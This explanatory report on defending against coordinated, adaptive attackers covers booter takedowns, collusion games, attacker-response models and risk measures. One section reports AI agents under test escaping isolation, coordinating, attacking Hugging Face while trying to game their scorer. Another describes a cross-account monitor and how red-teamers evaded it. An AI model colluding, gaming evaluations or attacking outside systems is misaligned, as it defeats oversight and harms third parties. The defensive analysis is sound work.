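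When attackers take victims one after another, the first victim can warn the second. When they examine nineteen organisations at almost the same time, those organisations have much less opportunity to warn each other. Simultaneous attacks also cause delays inside a firm. A response team that needs two hours for each incident will not start on the last of five simultaneous incidents until eight hours have passed, even if it could have handled all five comfortably over a week.

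The three-route example assumes that each attack uses one route, so its results don't hold when attackers use several at once. An attack on all three would cause a loss of 11 units without protection, compared with an average of 3.0 for an attack on one. The firm's single unit of reinforcement can prevent at most 6 of the 11, so the firm would lose at least 5 wherever it placed that unit. To reduce the loss further, it would need more protection or a way to keep losses from happening together, such as a spending limit that covers every route.

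### Agents that organised themselves

Nobody planned the largest coordinated incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR estimates that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

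Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly, and they were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. The attack grew out of this search and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

The agents divided up the work without being told to. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation, says in a summary with the same title that within hours of one agent finding a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds were using it.

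Some agents ran experiments that risked failure on their own tasks because the results would help the others. This is an extreme version of learning across accounts. A human fraudster loses something when a firm bans an account, and may be reluctant to sacrifice it to help others. The agents were less reluctant, and METR concludes that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

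METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They also missed a small fraction of the messages. The exact counts may therefore be somewhat off, but these errors wouldn't change the main finding for a firm that runs many AI agents, which is that separate agents may still coordinate if they share any service where one can leave something for another to find.

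### What happens after a takedown

If coordination makes attackers stronger, breaking up the services they share should make them weaker. The best evidence comes from "booters", websites that charge a few dollars a month to flood someone else's server or home connection with traffic until it stops working. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied two waves of police seizures of these sites.

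In December 2022 police took the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Of the 48, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, and 23 never did. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, and all of them returned, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of the 11 had already come back once, so the second wave fell mainly on the most determined operators, and its higher return rate does not show that the criminals had become impossible to discourage.

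The returning sites had 80–90% fewer visits than before, even though most had chosen addresses very similar to their old ones. But the number of attacks worldwide, after falling by 20–40% following the first wave, recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters may have taken the business, or that customers found other ways to attack. The two largest services, which by their own figures accounted for more than half of all attacks, survived both waves.

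The police may have caused only part of the fall. The first wave came just before Christmas, and two of the four datasets in the study also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Six weeks is therefore probably an overestimate of how long the relief lasted.

In an earlier operation, in December 2018, police seized 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that three days later one of them had a new address and was among the world's million most popular websites. Vu and colleagues note that attack numbers recovered in a few weeks that time too.

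The evidence about suppliers was more promising. Small booters often rent their attack capacity from larger ones, and ten suppliers handled 97% of the automated orders that Vu and colleagues recorded after the seizures. Ten is an unusually small number of businesses to shut down, if police could reach their equipment and operators as well as their web addresses.

Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which collected registrations and then warned users that they were breaking the law. The sites had about 7,000 visits in two months, with activity peaking for about a week and then mostly stopping. But forum members began warning each other about traps, and talked more about the risk of arrest than they had five years earlier. The loss of trust may last longer than damage to websites, though forum posts are weak evidence of what people do.

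A firm can't arrest attackers itself, but it can expect a few quieter weeks after a well-publicised takedown. It shouldn't treat those weeks as evidence that its own defence has improved.

### Rewarding attackers unequally

A defender may be able to discourage cooperation by changing what each attacker gets from it. Gholami, Wilder and colleagues (2016) studied this using a "collusive security game" in *A Game Theoretic Approach on Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries*. One defender protects targets against two attackers, each of whom can reach only some of them. The attackers see how likely the defender is to guard each target, then decide whether to work alone or collude. If they collude, they split their combined payoff equally, and each successful attack earns a bonus that also adds to the defender's loss.

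Suppose each attacker would make 4 alone, and collusion adds 1 to what each brings in. Together they make 10 and take 5 each, so both agree to collude and the defender loses 10. The defender then moves some guards, so that one attacker would make 5.1 alone and the other 2.9. If they collude, they would still make 10 and take 5 each, but the better-placed attacker refuses because 5 is less than 5.1. The defender now loses only 8, without hiring any more guards.

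The general rule follows from the same comparison. Let k₁ and k₂ be what the two attackers expect to make alone, with k₁ the larger, and let ε be the bonus. Collusion gives each attacker at most (k₁ + k₂)/2 + ε. The better-placed attacker does at least as well alone if

k₁ ≥ (k₁ + k₂)/2 + ε, which is the same as k₁ − k₂ ≥ 2ε.

A gap of twice the bonus is therefore always enough to break up the partnership. A smaller gap may be enough, because guards stop some attacks and the attackers earn no bonus from those.

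Gholami and colleagues then tested the idea on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each player acted as a poacher hunting hippopotamuses in one half of a park, and could see the number of animals and the chance of capture in every square. The bonus was 1, and the researchers tested gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Perfectly rational players should have abruptly stopped colluding once the gap reached 0.8 or 0.9, depending on where the animals were.

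As the gap grew, fewer of the better-placed players chose to collude, as the theory predicts. But the change was gradual, and the defender needed a wider gap than predicted to get the best result. Most of the worse-placed players, who stood to gain from sharing, wanted to collude at every gap. In a shorter companion paper, *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Gholami, Wilder and colleagues connect the gradual change with inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes that people can feel even when they are ahead. They report that defences built on a model of how people actually chose did better against human players than defences built for rational players.

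The theory's weakest assumption is that attackers split the takings equally. In the example, the better-placed attacker could ask for 6 of the 10 and leave 4 for the partner, who would make only 2.9 alone. Both would be better off colluding, and the inequality the defender created between them would not stop them. Criminals do negotiate shares, so a firm should expect this method to work only where bargaining is difficult, for instance between strangers who can't check each other's takings. The players in the experiment could not bargain and had no reputation to protect.

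The method also works only if the attackers have separate interests. The 44 agents in the Japanese campaign were all part of one operation, so it makes no difference which of them gets a larger reward. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks, but some were willing to fail at their own to help the group. Unequal rewards are unlikely to divide a swarm of AI agents with one owner, though they could conceivably divide a burglar from a ransomware group.

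Reducing the bonus may be more practical than widening the gap. Stolen access is valuable to a second group only if it still works when they get it, so a firm can make it worth less to them by having log-in sessions expire quickly. The fake booters had a similar effect because they made customers less sure of what they were buying. Neither measure requires knowing what each attacker could earn alone, which a firm almost never knows.

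### Pooling weak signals

Against many accounts under one owner, the firm's best hope is to recognise that they belong together. An ordinary monitor for an AI system examines one conversation at a time, and can miss an attack whose parts each look harmless. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares conversations across accounts. It works in four steps:

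1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another program turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar requests have similar numbers.
3. The system adds the request to the most similar group of earlier requests, whichever accounts they came from, or starts a new group if nothing is close enough.
4. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads the suspicious requests together and decides whether they are parts of one attack.

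Suppose an ordinary monitor raises the alarm at a score of 0.8. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.4, would all get through. A pooled system adds up the scores in each group, so with a threshold of 1.8, their total of 2.0 would trigger a review. The system compares each request with a summary of each group rather than with every earlier request, and the language model reads only a few requests, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

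Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic that included attack campaigns, each splitting a hacking task across accounts. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. With ten times as much harmless traffic as harmful, the pooled monitor caught 81–87% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.7% of harmless conversations. With a hundred times as much harmless traffic, the pooled monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, and each wrongly refused something in about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

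Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows when harmless traffic becomes very heavy. That isn't clear from these figures, because the gap is 6 to 12 percentage points in the lighter traffic and 11 in the heavier, at different false-alarm rates. Even the better monitor missed a third of the campaigns in the heavier traffic, and a real service might have thousands of harmless conversations for every harmful one. The definition of "caught" is also generous, because a campaign may do a lot of damage before the monitor refuses one of its requests.

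Six testers who could see inside the system then attacked it for two months, using more than a thousand user identities. They found weaknesses, which the team used to improve the design, and Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker can still hide. But the monitor also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to break its rules. The testers had reused variations of the same attack under new identities, which made the identities easy to connect. An attacker can avoid this by inventing a new attack for each identity, but then each identity takes much more work to use.

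An attacker can still be likely to succeed after the firm has linked most of their accounts. Take the attacker with 100 accounts and 5 tries on each, and suppose the firm links 80 of the accounts and allows those 80 a total of 5 failures. The other 20 still have 100 tries, which makes 105 in all, and the attacker succeeds with probability 65%. To get this below 10%, the firm would have to link 99 of the 100 accounts.

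### False alarms and privacy

A false-alarm rate of 1.5% produces many wrongful refusals when traffic is heavy. One test stream mixed 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 harmless ones, so the monitor would have refused something in about 400 harmless conversations. A support agent that answers 2,000 customers a day would wrongly refuse about 30 of them, probably mostly on days when nobody was attacking. Pooling can still reduce false alarms. At one setting, the pooled monitor caught 85% of campaigns with false alarms in 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9% for the ordinary monitor at the same catch rate.

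Some customers would probably face more of the false alarms than others. Professional network testers ask questions that resemble an attacker's, so they would often end up in the same group as real attackers. A pooled monitor could then block a tester's request partly because of what strangers had written, and the tester would have no way to see or dispute that evidence.

The system also reduces privacy for people who never trigger an alarm, because it has to process everyone's conversations to find the few that belong together, and it stores the more suspicious ones for comparison. Deleting them after a week would miss patient attackers, but keeping them for a year would create a large collection of private messages worth stealing. Attackers can also divide their accounts among several companies, which no single company's monitor would detect. Companies could catch more of these attackers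 by sharing customers' conversations, but that would intrude much more on privacy, and nobody has yet measured how much it would help.

The firm in the example would probably do better with a narrower kind of pooling. Thieves who trick the support agent into paying refunds can write a different message from every account, but they still need somewhere to send the money. The firm could compare only the bank accounts and cards that receive refunds, which it already has to record, and hold any payment to a destination that several apparently unrelated customers share. Some of those customers would be family members with a joint account, and a short delay would harm them much less than a refusal. This check wouldn't protect the customer database, because a thief can copy records without giving the firm a bank account to check.

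## Predict where attackers will go once they see the defence

A thief who can no longer collect refunds from the support agent may try the customer database next. The firm has to predict moves like this before it spends money on defences.

Suppose the firm places its one unit of reinforcement to minimise the average loss at past attack frequencies. Each tenth of a unit on Route B (the support agent) lowers the average by 0.18, while a tenth on Route A (the database) or Route C (the build server) lowers it by only 0.06. The firm therefore puts the whole unit on B, and the predicted loss falls from 3.0 to 1.2 units per attack. But an attacker who sees the new defence will find that B now yields nothing, C yields 2 units and A still yields 6. If switching routes is easy, the attacker takes the database and the firm loses 6 units, five times what it predicted.

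Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out the best way to place protection against chance events and against an opponent when each extra unit of protection helps as much as the last, as in the three-route example. The defender should concentrate protection on the sites where it does the most good if the risk comes from chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the risk comes from an opponent.

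The common practice of dividing a budget in proportion to risk matches neither answer, and in the example it does badly whether or not attackers move. It would put 20% on A, 60% on B and 20% on C. The firm would lose 1.68 units per attack if attackers stayed put, which is more than if it put everything on B, and 4.8 if they moved to the database, which is only a little less.

### Risk rankings and private research

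Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise a US Department of Homeland Security formula for terrorism risk, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage if it does. They argue that both probabilities depend on what the attacker knows, which may include the defender's own analysis.

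Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker gets hold of the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, where guards are probably waiting, and the bottom two, which probably wouldn't work, and carries out the one in the middle. The attacks ranked most likely now have no chance of happening, because the attacker saw the ranking. A less confident attacker might instead copy whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed. The experts' prediction would then come true because the attacker followed it, and a ranking chosen at random would have been just as accurate.

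Both stories require a leak, but Brown and Cox have another example in which keeping the risk assessment secret doesn't help. An attacker can strike one of two ports. Both sides know that an attack has a 30% chance of success at the harder port and a 60% chance at the easier one. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at both.

The attacker only wants to succeed, so the obvious prediction is an attack on the easier port. Protecting that port alone would save 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting the protection would save 480,000. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether an attack on the easier port would work. There is a 60% chance that it would. Otherwise the attacker goes to the harder port and succeeds there 30% of the time. Protecting only the easier port still saves 540,000 lives, but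 splitting the protection now saves 576,000:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but the defender failed to consider what the attacker could learn before choosing. That research matters only if it can change the attacker's choice. If it could move the 60% only to 40% or 80%, and the 30% only to 25% or 35%, the attacker would always choose the easier port, and the defender should protect only that one.

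Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both ports perfectly. There is a 28% chance that neither attack would work and the attacker stays at home. Brown and Cox describe this as the lowest risk to the defender, but it is the lowest risk of an attack, not of a successful one. By their numbers, the attacker succeeds 72% of the time after researching both ports, 72% after researching only the easier one and 60% without any research. A firm shouldn't be reassured by fewer attempts if attackers have become better at choosing them.

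Past success rates can mislead too. Brown and Cox give invented figures for two methods of attack, here called X and Y:

| Attackers | Successes with method X | Successes with method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with Y, but a defender who has only the bottom row would conclude that X is more dangerous and block it. X looks more dangerous only because elite attackers used it far more often, presumably for some other reason, such as a larger reward. If blocking X pushes everyone towards Y, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

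### Best response

The simplest model of the attacker's reaction is the best response. If route i pays v_i when unprotected and has a share x_i of reinforcement, the attacker picks the route with the largest value of

v_i × (1 − x_i).

If the firm puts half its unit of protection on A and half on B, the three routes are worth 3, 1.5 and 2 to the attacker. The attacker still chooses the database (A), and the firm loses 3 units. The firm could reduce its loss by moving protection from B to A until another route was worth as much to the attacker as A.

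A defender who keeps adjusting like this usually ends up with several routes that look equally good to the attacker. The standard model then assumes that the attacker picks whichever hurts the defender least. This assumption doesn't matter in the three-route example, because the attacker gains what the firm loses. But suppose the attacker gains 2 from either of two routes, while the firm loses 2 from an attack on the first and 5 from an attack on the second. The standard model predicts a loss of 2, but if attackers choose between the routes by tossing a coin, the firm loses 3.5 on average.

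In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) show how large this error can become. They simulated a defender choosing where to put decoys in a network of 16 computers and physical devices with real, documented flaws. In one version, the best-response plan left nine targets tied. The defender expected to lose 63 points but lost about 80 against simulated attackers who spread across the tied targets.

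### Quantal response

People make mistakes, and they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Quantal response, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, builds this into the prediction. If U_i is what route i is worth to the attacker, the probability of choosing it is

e^(λU_i) / (sum of e^(λU_j) over all routes j).

The number λ measures how closely attackers follow their own interests. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows their choices approach the best response. At λ = 0.69, attackers choose a route twice as often as a route worth one unit less to them.

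The firm can try to estimate λ from its records. B used to be worth 3 to attackers and C used to be worth 2, and attackers chose B twice as often, which fits λ = 0.69. But A was worth 6 and received only 10% of attacks, whereas the formula predicts that it would be attacked most. The firm can explain this by assuming that the extra difficulty of reaching the database lowered A's value to attackers by 5.6, to 0.4. The three routes then have weights of about 1.3, 8 and 4, which reproduce the old shares of 10%, 60% and 30%.

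If the firm now puts everything on B, that route's weight falls from 8 to 1. The model predicts that 21% of attackers will go to A, 16% to B and 63% to C, with an expected loss of 2.5 units. That is about twice the loss the firm would calculate by assuming last year's percentages still hold, even though the model fits those percentages perfectly. If the extra cost of reaching the database falls to a tenth, 90% of attackers go there and the expected loss is 5.5 units.

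Rahman and colleagues compared decoy plans based on quantal response with plans based on best response. They tested six assumed values of λ against six true values in four versions of their game. The quantal plan did better in all 144 comparisons, even when the assumed λ was far off. But the advantage was often tiny. In the version they describe in most detail, it was between 0.03 and 0.49 points on a loss of about 77, or less than 1%. The gains of 46% to 175% in their summary come from separate runs with rescaled payoffs.

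They also tested a quantal plan, without retuning it, against 18 simulated attackers, some of whom followed quite different rules. It beat the best-response plan against 12, roughly tied with it against two, and lost narrowly against four, all of whom usually or always picked the single best target. A defender who expects errors thus seems to do only slightly worse when the attacker makes none.

A perfect attacker is not always the most dangerous. In one of the smaller games, the defender lost 48.9 points against a perfect attacker and 51.2 against a moderately careless one. The two sides valued the targets differently, so a careless attacker could mistakenly hit a target that mattered more to the defender.

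### Adversarial risk analysis

Both models need a figure for what each route is worth to the attacker. Adversarial risk analysis is a method for defenders who don't have one. The defender lists the goals and beliefs that the attacker might have, gives each a probability, and works out what each possible attacker would do. The predicted chance of an attack on a route is the chance that this route turns out to be the attacker's best choice:

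P(attack on i | defence) = P(i is the attacker's best response to the defence).

Wang and Neil (2021), in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples*, begin with a single attacker whose goals the defender can guess. An attack costs 100 and earns 200 if it succeeds, which happens 80% of the time against an undefended system and 20% of the time against a defended one. The attacker can expect to gain 60 by attacking an undefended system (0.8 × 200 − 100) and to lose 60 by attacking a defended one. The defence costs 100, and a successful attack costs the defender 200. Without the defence, the defender can expect an attack that costs 160 on average, so the defender should pay the 100 and can then expect no attack.

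The method becomes more useful when the defender is unsure about the attacker. In the three-route example, suppose a thief could sell the database for anything between 0 and 6 units, with all values equally likely. If the defender puts everything on B, the thief can get 2 units from the build server, and so prefers the database if it would sell for more than that. The probability of this is two-thirds, and the expected loss is 4.67 units.

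The prediction also depends on what the thief believes. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the thief hasn't noticed the new protection on B and still expects to make 3 units there. The predicted shares become 62.5% for A, 12.5% for B and 25% for C, and the expected loss falls to 4.25.

The firm can check these assumptions against its records. They imply that half of all attacks under the old defence would have gone to the database, but only 10% did. Either the assumptions are wrong, perhaps because they leave out how hard it is to get in, or something has changed since.

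*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* studies a Spanish document-management company with 60 staff, whose competitor might flood its website with traffic to win over its customers. The competitor weighs the customers it could gain against the damage to its reputation if someone traced the attack. The paper models only this attack as a decision, and gives fires and ordinary computer viruses fixed probabilities, since they don't depend on a rival's plans. This division makes sense for most firms, because they face both accidents and deliberate attacks.

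Wang and Neil point out that, unlike classical game theory, the method doesn't assume that each side knows the other's goals. But the defender has to supply many more probabilities, and a careless defender could choose ones that justify a decision already made.

### Attackers' attitudes to risk

So far the attacker has cared only about average gain. Real attackers may prefer a small but likely gain to a large but unlikely one, or the reverse. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe, 2015) cites studies which concluded that al-Qaeda's planners were risk-averse, even though those who carried out the attacks risked their lives.

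Their example has one guard and two targets. A successful attack earns the attacker 1 point at the small target and 2 at the large one, and a captured attacker loses 1 point at either. If the guard protects the small target 40% of the time and the large one 60%, the attacker gains an average of 0.2 points by attacking either. In the standard model, the attacker then chooses the large target, which is better for the defender. But a risk-averse attacker prefers the small target, where the chance of success is 60% instead of 40%. If the defender loses 1,000 points when an attack there succeeds, the average loss is about 600. The 1,000 could be any number, so the defender's possible loss has no upper limit.

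In this case, the guard can fix the problem by dividing the time equally between the two targets. The chance of capture is then the same at both, and the large target has the bigger prize, so any attacker who prefers more to less will go there, whatever their attitude to risk. The defender's result is only 0.2 points worse than the one expected under the original plan.

Qian and colleagues also prove that this uncertainty does not affect the best defence in zero-sum games, where the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. A risk-neutral attacker would choose the target with the greatest expected loss, and an attacker with a different attitude to risk could do no more expected harm by choosing another. The defender can therefore prepare for the whole range of risk-averse attackers by making the greatest expected loss at any target as small as possible. The three-route example is zero-sum,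 but real break-ins usually aren't, because a victim may spend far more on lawyers and repairs than the thief earns.

When the attacker and defender value the targets differently, the attacker's attitude to risk can change where protection should go. In the model in *The Role of Risk Preferences in a Multi-Target Defender-Attacker Resource Allocation Game* (Zhang, Zhuang and Jose, 2017), the target that the attacker values most should get more protection as the attacker becomes more risk-seeking. Wrongly assuming that the attacker is risk-neutral does the most damage in that case.

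Galinkin, Carter and Mancoridis (2021), in *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem*, show how attitude can affect the choice of method. They represent the value of a gain v as

u(v) = (1 − e^(−αv)) / α,

where α is positive for risk-averse attackers and negative for risk-seeking ones. Their attacker chooses between a program that records keystrokes, which detectors miss about 6% of the time, and ransomware, which they miss about 0.3% of the time. A risk-neutral attacker would choose ransomware if it paid about 23 times as much. With α = 0.04 it would have to pay more than 60 times as much, and with α = −0.04 only about 16 times. These values of α are illustrations, though, and nobody measured them in real attackers.

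Attempts to measure such attitudes have had mixed results. For *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025), Kim, Carney and colleagues gave psychological tests to 33 security professionals, who then spent two days attacking a simulated company network. People who described themselves as more willing to take risks tried more often to gain access and collect data. Those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking put less effort into scanning and more into moving between machines. Expertise didn't predict which techniques people used.

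The result for risk-taking is weaker than it looks. The counts varied 3.6 times as much as the statistical model allows for. This normally makes tests less cautious, although Kim and colleagues say it makes theirs more cautious. With the usual correction, the overall link with reflective thinking would remain statistically significant, but the link with risk-taking would not.

*A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested student attackers for loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. The researchers told the students they could keep what they had earned or risk it by continuing. Loss aversion had no significant effect on their decisions. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it gives companies no reason to count on attackers' fear of losing what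 they have already gained.

### Experiments with human players

The prediction models themselves have had much larger tests. For *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues recruited 547 people to play 11,102 games. In most games, three guards protected eight targets, and players could see the reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a guard at each target before choosing one to attack.

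Ordinary quantal response predicted the players' choices badly. Its predictions were statistically consistent with what people did in only 8% of 100 test games. Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the average gain with a simpler score:

−9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty),

where penalties are negative numbers. This raised the figure to 51%. Players seem to have weighed the guards, the reward and the penalty separately instead of multiplying them out. According to these weights, a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of a guard put players off about as much as a loss of 2.7 points of reward.

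The researchers used this revised model to plan defences and compared the results with those of a rival method, MATCH. MATCH limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker makes a mistake, but doesn't predict the mistakes. The revised model did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 games with online workers, and significantly worse in one.

They repeated the games with 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The revised model beat best-response planning in all 22 games, 19 of them by a statistically significant margin. Its lead over MATCH shrank to six significant wins and three significant losses, with no significant difference in the other 13 games. Measured with ordinary quantal response, the experts were only a little more sensitive to a target's value than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. This means that when one target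 was worth a point more than another, the experts were about 2.5 times as likely to choose the better one, and the workers about 2.2 times.

These results favour modelling human error, but Nguyen and colleagues chose games in which the competing methods recommended noticeably different defences, so the choice of model probably matters less in an average game. The players also had accurate figures for every target, which a burglar or hacker rarely has.

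In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues tested what happens when attackers return. Players acted as poachers in a park with 25 areas and nine rangers, in five rounds over several weeks. After each round, the researchers fitted their models to the players' choices and used the refitted models to plan new patrols.

Players changed their behaviour depending on whether their last attack had succeeded, and existing models predicted their choices poorly in the early rounds. Players avoided the most heavily guarded areas but often chose moderately guarded ones, and Nguyen and colleagues' model sometimes wrongly implied that poachers were attracted to rangers. A new model that accounted for past successes and failures predicted better in every round.

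Kar and colleagues concluded that the early models were limited more by the variety of their data than by the amount. Players had seen only a few levels of protection, so their choices showed little about how they would react to other levels. Most firms have the same problem, because a thousand attacks under one defence may show very little about how attackers will respond to the next.

None of these players was an AI agent. An agent that tries every route would probably make fewer of the mistakes that quantal response describes, so a firm that expects such attackers should give more weight to the best response and be wary of a λ estimated from people.

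### Is it all guesswork?

A security manager might reasonably object that nobody knows λ, or what a stranger would pay for a stolen database, whereas last year's attacks are known to have happened. Brown and Cox offer some support for this objection, citing research in which experts' forecasts of what other countries and political leaders would do were slightly less useful than random guesses.

Ford's *Real-World Evaluation and Deployment of Adversary Attack Prediction Models* compared 41 models for predicting poaching, using data from a national park in Uganda. Decision trees, which sort places by a series of simple questions, predicted attacks better than an elaborate model from the quantal-response family. In a month-long trial, rangers who followed the new system's predictions made ten times as many finds as the historical average. A firm that wants to predict where attackers will strike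 next month under much the same defence may well do better with a simple statistical model than with a model of how attackers make decisions.

However, a month is a short time for poachers to notice new patrols and adapt. Attacks are also easier to predict under a familiar defence than under a new one, and the firm needs predictions for a new defence to decide where to put its reinforcement.

A frequency table can't avoid the problem, because anyone who uses it to choose a new defence is also using a model of the attacker. It is a model in which nobody responds, even if the old favourite now pays nothing. That may be a fair description of attackers who reuse old methods for years, but the firm should have to defend the assumption like any other. The predictions for a firm that puts everything on Route B compare as follows:

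| Assumption about attackers | Share going to A, B and C | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| They don't respond | 10%, 60%, 30% | 1.2 |
| Quantal response, database costly to reach | 21%, 16%, 63% | 2.5 |
| Uncertain goals and beliefs | 62.5%, 12.5%, 25% | 4.25 |
| Quantal response, that cost falls tenfold | 90%, 2%, 8% | 5.5 |
| Best response | 100%, 0%, 0% | 6.0 |

The predictions vary widely, so the objection is right that the firm can't know its loss to the nearest unit. But every model in which attackers respond predicts at least twice the loss in the top row. The firm doesn't need to know which of these models is correct to see that putting everything on B is a gamble that attackers won't move. Another placement could hold the loss to 2 units wherever they went.

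Attackers' goals may also be easier to learn than their next move. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to infer attackers' preferences from the traces they leave in computer logs. In the attacks it examines, preferences tended to stay the same even when the tools changed. If that holds more widely, old incidents would still be evidence of what attackers want even after the defence changes, but not a forecast of where they will go.

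Brown and Cox recommend that a defender consider every set of attack probabilities that fits what the defender knows, rather than settle on one. Together these form an *uncertainty set*, and the defender chooses the defence whose worst expected loss across it is smallest. For the ports, the uncertainty set would include both an attacker who always chooses the easier port and one who turns to the harder port 40% of the time. The defender can then prepare for both without finding out how much research the attacker has done.

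## Choose how much weight the worst losses get

The firm can put everything on the support agent and rely on attackers not moving, or choose a placement that limits the loss wherever they go. The choice depends on how much more the firm will accept in ordinary losses to avoid a very bad one. A *risk measure* is a rule for making that tradeoff. It turns the distribution of possible losses into one number, and the firm looks for the placement with the smallest number.

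### Five risk measures

L is the loss from one attack, p_i is the probability that the attack comes by route i, and L_i is the loss on that route once the reinforcement is in place.

The *expected loss* is the sum of p_i × L_i over all routes. It doesn't depend on how the losses are spread, so a guaranteed loss of 1 unit counts the same as a 1% chance of losing 100.

*Value-at-risk*, or VaR, is the loss that the firm stays within in all but the worst fraction α of cases:

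VaR_α(L) = the smallest t for which P(L ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α.

It ignores how bad the cases beyond that point are.

*CVaR*, which some writers call expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases:

CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) × the integral of VaR_u(L) for u from 0 to α.

CVaR equals the expected loss at α = 1 and approaches the worst-case loss as α shrinks. *Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent formula that is easier to compute: the minimum over ν of ν + (1/α) × E[max(L − ν, 0)]. CVaR depends only on the tail, so two defences with the same worst 5% get the same score even if one loses far more on ordinary days. Many authors use 1 − α as the level, writing 0.95 for the worst 5%.

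The *entropic* or exponential measure is

(1/θ) × ln E[e^(θL)],

where a larger θ gives large losses more weight. It takes account of every loss that has a positive probability, but θ has no everyday meaning, and its value depends on whether the firm counts in dollars or in units of $100,000.

The *worst case* is the largest L_i. It ignores probabilities altogether.

| Measure | No reinforcement | Everything on B | 2/3 on A, 1/3 on B |
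|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| VaR, α = 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Entropic, θ = 1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Worst case | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The last column is all 2s because that placement leaves a loss of 2 units on every route. It is no better by VaR than putting everything on B, even though putting everything on B leaves the database (A) unprotected. Attacks on the database made up only 10% of the record, and VaR at α = 0.2 does not count losses that rare.

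### Heavy tails

Real losses vary much more than 6, 3 and 2. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) analysed publicly reported security incidents from 2015 to 2024 and found a median loss of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) used US insurance claims, which include many smaller incidents. Half the paid claims were above $83,000, 10% were above $920,000 and 2.5% were above $5 million. Verizon deliberately left out the exact average but says it has seven figures, so it is larger than at least 90% of the paid claims.

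The example sets the loss on Route C, the build server, at $200,000. In Verizon's data, claims involving malicious or faulty code in widely used software had a median of about $253,000, but the top 2.5% exceeded $100 million, and insurance policy limits held those figures down. The claims came from organisations that the software harmed, so they don't directly estimate what its maker would lose, but they do show that a firm can learn little about a bad loss from a typical one.

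Statisticians often describe such losses with a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is roughly

P(L > x) ≈ C / x^k.

A smaller k means a heavier tail. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) extracted more than 150 events with several victims each from insurance claims for 2020–2024, and found that events with ten times as many victims were only five to seven times rarer. Because frequency falls more slowly than size grows, larger events add more to the average than smaller ones, and most of the average comes from events larger than any in the data. The number of victims is only a rough guide to cost, although the four known billion-dollar events of those years were all among the ten with the most victims.

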